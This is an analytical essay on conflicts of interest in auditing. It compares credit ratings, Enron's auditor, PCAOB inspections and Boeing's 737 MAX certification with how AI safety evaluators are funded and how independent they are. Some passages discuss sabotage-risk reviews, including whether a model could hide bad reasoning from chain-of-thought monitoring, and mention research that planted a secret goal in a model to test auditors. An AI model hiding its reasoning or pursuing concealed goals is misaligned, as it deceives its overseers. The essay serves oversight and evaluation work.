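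According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006. S&P agreed to pay a $1.375 billion penalty only in 2015. Scholl argues that an agency that refused to give such ratings would have lost market share at once, whereas those that gave them faced penalties only about a decade later, and the penalties never threatened their survival.

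### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from the account.

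Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and the partners who managed the account. An auditing firm can be financially independent of a client even if the people who do the audit are not.

Andersen lost most of its clients within months, after employees destroyed documents about Enron and prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save it. The collapse shows that L can be as large as the value of the whole firm. The risk of such a loss did not make the partners careful enough, perhaps because they thought exposure was unlikely or expected to retire before it happened.

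Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It lowers V by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The company still pays the auditor, but independent directors, rather than managers, now hire and oversee it. The lead partner has to hand over the client after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client, the firm generally cannot audit that company for a one-year cooling-off period.

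### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects accounting firms under SEC supervision. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so no single accounting firm can threaten its budget. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer.

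PCAOB inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky. They read the auditor's working papers, question its staff and judge whether the evidence supported the opinion. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the client. It keeps criticism of a firm's internal quality controls private if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. It can also fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies.

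Some of the best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. These companies need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments did not allow its inspectors into the country. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. A 2020 study by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study measured how much fraud the inspections prevented.

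In 2023, PCAOB inspectors concluded that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors look for risky ones, but two decades of inspection have not eliminated careless work.

An audit firm can also compromise its inspector. The accounting firm KPMG hired several PCAOB employees, who passed it confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

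### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the work. At Boeing, authorised engineers make technical findings on the agency's behalf. The FAA once appointed these engineers individually, and they reported to it directly. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selects and manages them. It also pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

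Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know this when they approved the plane. A House committee found in 2020 that some Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

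These engineers depended on Boeing for their whole careers, rather than competing for clients as rating agencies do, so V was very large. The FAA had also delegated so much of the work that it had trouble noticing what it wasn't told. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so delegation was not the only cause. In response, Congress required the FAA to resume approving the engineers individually and banned managers from interfering with them.

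Stein and colleagues use aviation as their example of close public involvement in audits. But the 737 MAX shows that such involvement may mean little if officials approve findings they haven't checked. An AI agency with a small staff would face the same temptation to let developers' own safety teams certify their models.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, a funding programme at TED. It also earns some income from a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR says it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, but AVERI does accept money from such employees. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, more than four times the annual budget of the American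 government's testing centre.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. Donors who worry about AI might also prefer a reviewer that finds danger, which would bias reports in the opposite direction from a client's fee.

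Some non-profits accept money from AI companies. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI rather than auditing developers, receives most of its funding from grants and donations but some from large AI companies. It created a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, with OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, because the contract kept Epoch from disclosing it until late 2024. The nondisclosure kept readers from taking the sponsor into account, though it did not make the scores wrong.

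For-profit evaluators usually depend on developers more directly. They may also sell fixes for the faults they find. Gray Swan, for instance, tests models and sells tools to protect them, so it could gain from finding a weakness. This conflict is milder than being rewarded for staying silent about faults, but it can still distort an auditor's priorities.

Accenture has much larger business ties to Anthropic, the developer it will evaluate. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess alignment. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming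 tool. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Accenture is unlikely to need Anthropic's fees to survive. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron's fees were also a tiny share of revenue at Andersen, whose consulting arm had separated in 2000, before the Enron scandal, and become Accenture. Independence depends on how much the evaluators at Faculty and their managers rely on the client. If a rule like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley applied to AI, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and doing other business with it.

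Anthropic acknowledges the problem. It said it was funding the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture may also work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic.

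A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defined independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture qualifies as independent depends on whether one looks at the whole firm or the people doing the work.

### The open letter and AEF-1

The evaluators' open letter from September appeared on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that an evaluator should not:

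- belong to a frontier developer or be under its governance
- have other significant commercial business with the developer
- accept any reward that depends on its findings

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The letter does not forbid a developer to pay its evaluator a fixed fee, so Andersen's audit fee would have been acceptable, but its consulting work would not. The rating agencies' fees would have failed the third condition. Because even a fixed fee can end after one contract, the letter also calls for funding that gives evaluators confidence they will keep their income after an unflattering report. It does not specify where the money should come from.

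The signatories had interests of their own. Several work for non-profit evaluators that compete with firms like Accenture for access, though they signed in a personal capacity. Another signatory, Rajiv Dattani, co-founded the for-profit AI Underwriting Company.

The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of how evaluators could turn such conditions into standard terms. As early cases of adoption, the letter lists a Transluce evaluation on mental health, METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's published principles. A common standard could help an evaluator refuse bad terms, because competing evaluators would refuse them too. But a developer that dislikes AEF-1 can hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

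### What happened when METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models five times between October 2025 and November 2026. METR does this work unpaid, so the reviews offer some evidence of whether an unpaid auditor will criticise the company that gives it access.

The first concerned sabotage, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could reason its way to bad behaviour without revealing this in its chain of thought. METR thought this was possible in theory, and that Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring.

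An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the earlier issues in its published report. The exchange probably improved that report, much as accurate audits in Gujarat led plants to clean up. But readers who see only the final review cannot tell how much of the drop came from better evidence and how much from negotiation.

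METR handled this better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the February version and of a revision it received on March 3, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

METR's review in May was much harsher. The question was whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Besides objecting to Anthropic's staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

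Anthropic then proposed changes to its report. METR took them into account in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR directed readers to the original review. In October, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than it gave any other evaluator, so the criticism evidently hadn't ended the relationship.

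These reviews show that an unpaid reviewer can dissent in public. They also weaken the suspicion that METR's donors want it to exaggerate danger, since METR agreed at least twice that the risk was low. But no paid auditor reviewed the same reports, so the reviews don't show whether a paid one would have been more lenient. METR's criticism also had little consequence for Anthropic, because METR accepted the company's conclusion and the model was already on sale. Having to demand that a company stop a profitable release would test an auditor's independence much more.

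An auditor that refuses money can also remain dependent in other ways. METR, for example, uses free computing and needs goodwill to get access to the next model. In the formula, V would then be the value of future access. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, though METR approved the final text.

### Comparing the remedies

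Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, such as payment by insurers, regulators or an industry fund. They do not recommend one because there is so little evidence on how well these alternatives work. The table shows how five possible remedies would change the auditor's incentives.

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
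| Industry levy | A client cannot withhold the fee | Gujarat's central fund; the fee that supports the PCAOB |
| Assignment by a third party | A client cannot replace a critical auditor, so d falls to zero | Random assignment in Gujarat |
| Cooling-off period | Evaluators have less to gain from pleasing a possible employer, so V falls | Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year rule |
| Auditor of auditors | Careless work is more likely to come to light, so p rises | PCAOB inspections; back-checks |
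| Pay that depends on finding faults | Thorough work can earn more than leniency | Pay for accuracy in Gujarat's second year |

A levy could be small. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in Illinois, would pay $500,000 a year. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would cover an AAL-1 audit. A developer with $5 billion would pay $5 million, roughly the cost of continuous oversight at AAL-3. But the levy alone would not make auditors independent if the developer still chose among them. Developers could also underfund the system if they controlled the fund through a trade association.

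If auditors were assigned, a developer could not threaten to replace its auditor, but it would have to open its most secret projects to an auditor it did not choose. The developer could be allowed to reject a candidate for a stated security reason, but not for past criticism. Assignment also has powerful opponents. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final law required the SEC to study the proposal, which the SEC never put into effect.

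Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, in either direction. Such moves are common. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak worked at UK AISI before they joined OpenAI. In a field of a few hundred people, cooling-off periods would keep scarce experts idle. A ban limited to the companies an evaluator had recently assessed would do less harm than a ban on working for any developer.

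Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. Its inspectors would need to see some of the evidence behind an audit, which would expose the developer's secrets to another group. They could reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices and checking only a random sample. KPMG's experience suggests that the inspectors would need the strictest cooling-off period.

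### Rewards for finding faults

Paying auditors a bounty for every fault they find can make them less thorough. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han showed this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), using a mathematical model of the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark had proposed. In the model, developers may learn which regulators check carefully, and then behave safely only under those regulators.

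Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor 4 and a superficial one costs 1 (these figures are not from the paper). Developers behave safely under a thorough auditor, so the auditor finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses 4. Under a superficial auditor, developers cut corners, and the auditor catches them 20% of the time. With a bounty of 20, the superficial auditor earns 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 on average, so the bounty rewards superficial auditing.

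Bova and colleagues recommend that the government pay auditors every time, except when it discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of 10, the thorough auditor earns 10 − 4 = 6. The superficial auditor misses 80% of the unsafe behaviour. If r is the share of those misses that the government discovers, it earns

10 × (1 − 0.8r) − 1 = 9 − 8r

Thorough work pays better only if 9 − 8r is less than 6, where r is the share of misses the government discovers, so the government has to discover more than 37.5% of them. It might manage this with leaky filters, because other testers can try them. It would be much harder with a tendency that appears only in rare conditions. Under this kind of payment, someone therefore still has to check the auditors' work, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

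### Would competing verifiers race to please clients?

Random assignment would prevent the race to please clients that Scholl predicts, but he argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make private verification innovative. If he is right, a government can't have auditors who are both independent and improving. He also notes that officials have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. Officials could hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence for the same reason, since only a handful of organisations can do the work.

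Auditors could compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing clients if an assigning body gave more work, or better pay, to those whose findings proved most accurate. Under Gujarat's new system, auditors were still private firms, but plants could not hire or dismiss them. In the second year they earned more for accuracy, which gave them a reason to improve.

This requires a way to measure auditors' accuracy, which is harder for AI models than for chimneys. One method is to plant a fault in a model and see which auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. An assigning body could regularly test auditors this way without revealing which models had planted faults. Success with a planted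 fault might not predict success with one that arises in training, but officials would learn more from it than from a client's satisfaction.

Scholl's objection is therefore strong when developers choose their verifiers, but weaker when an independent body assigns them. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose, so a verifier that reported a serious fault could still lose the developer as a client.
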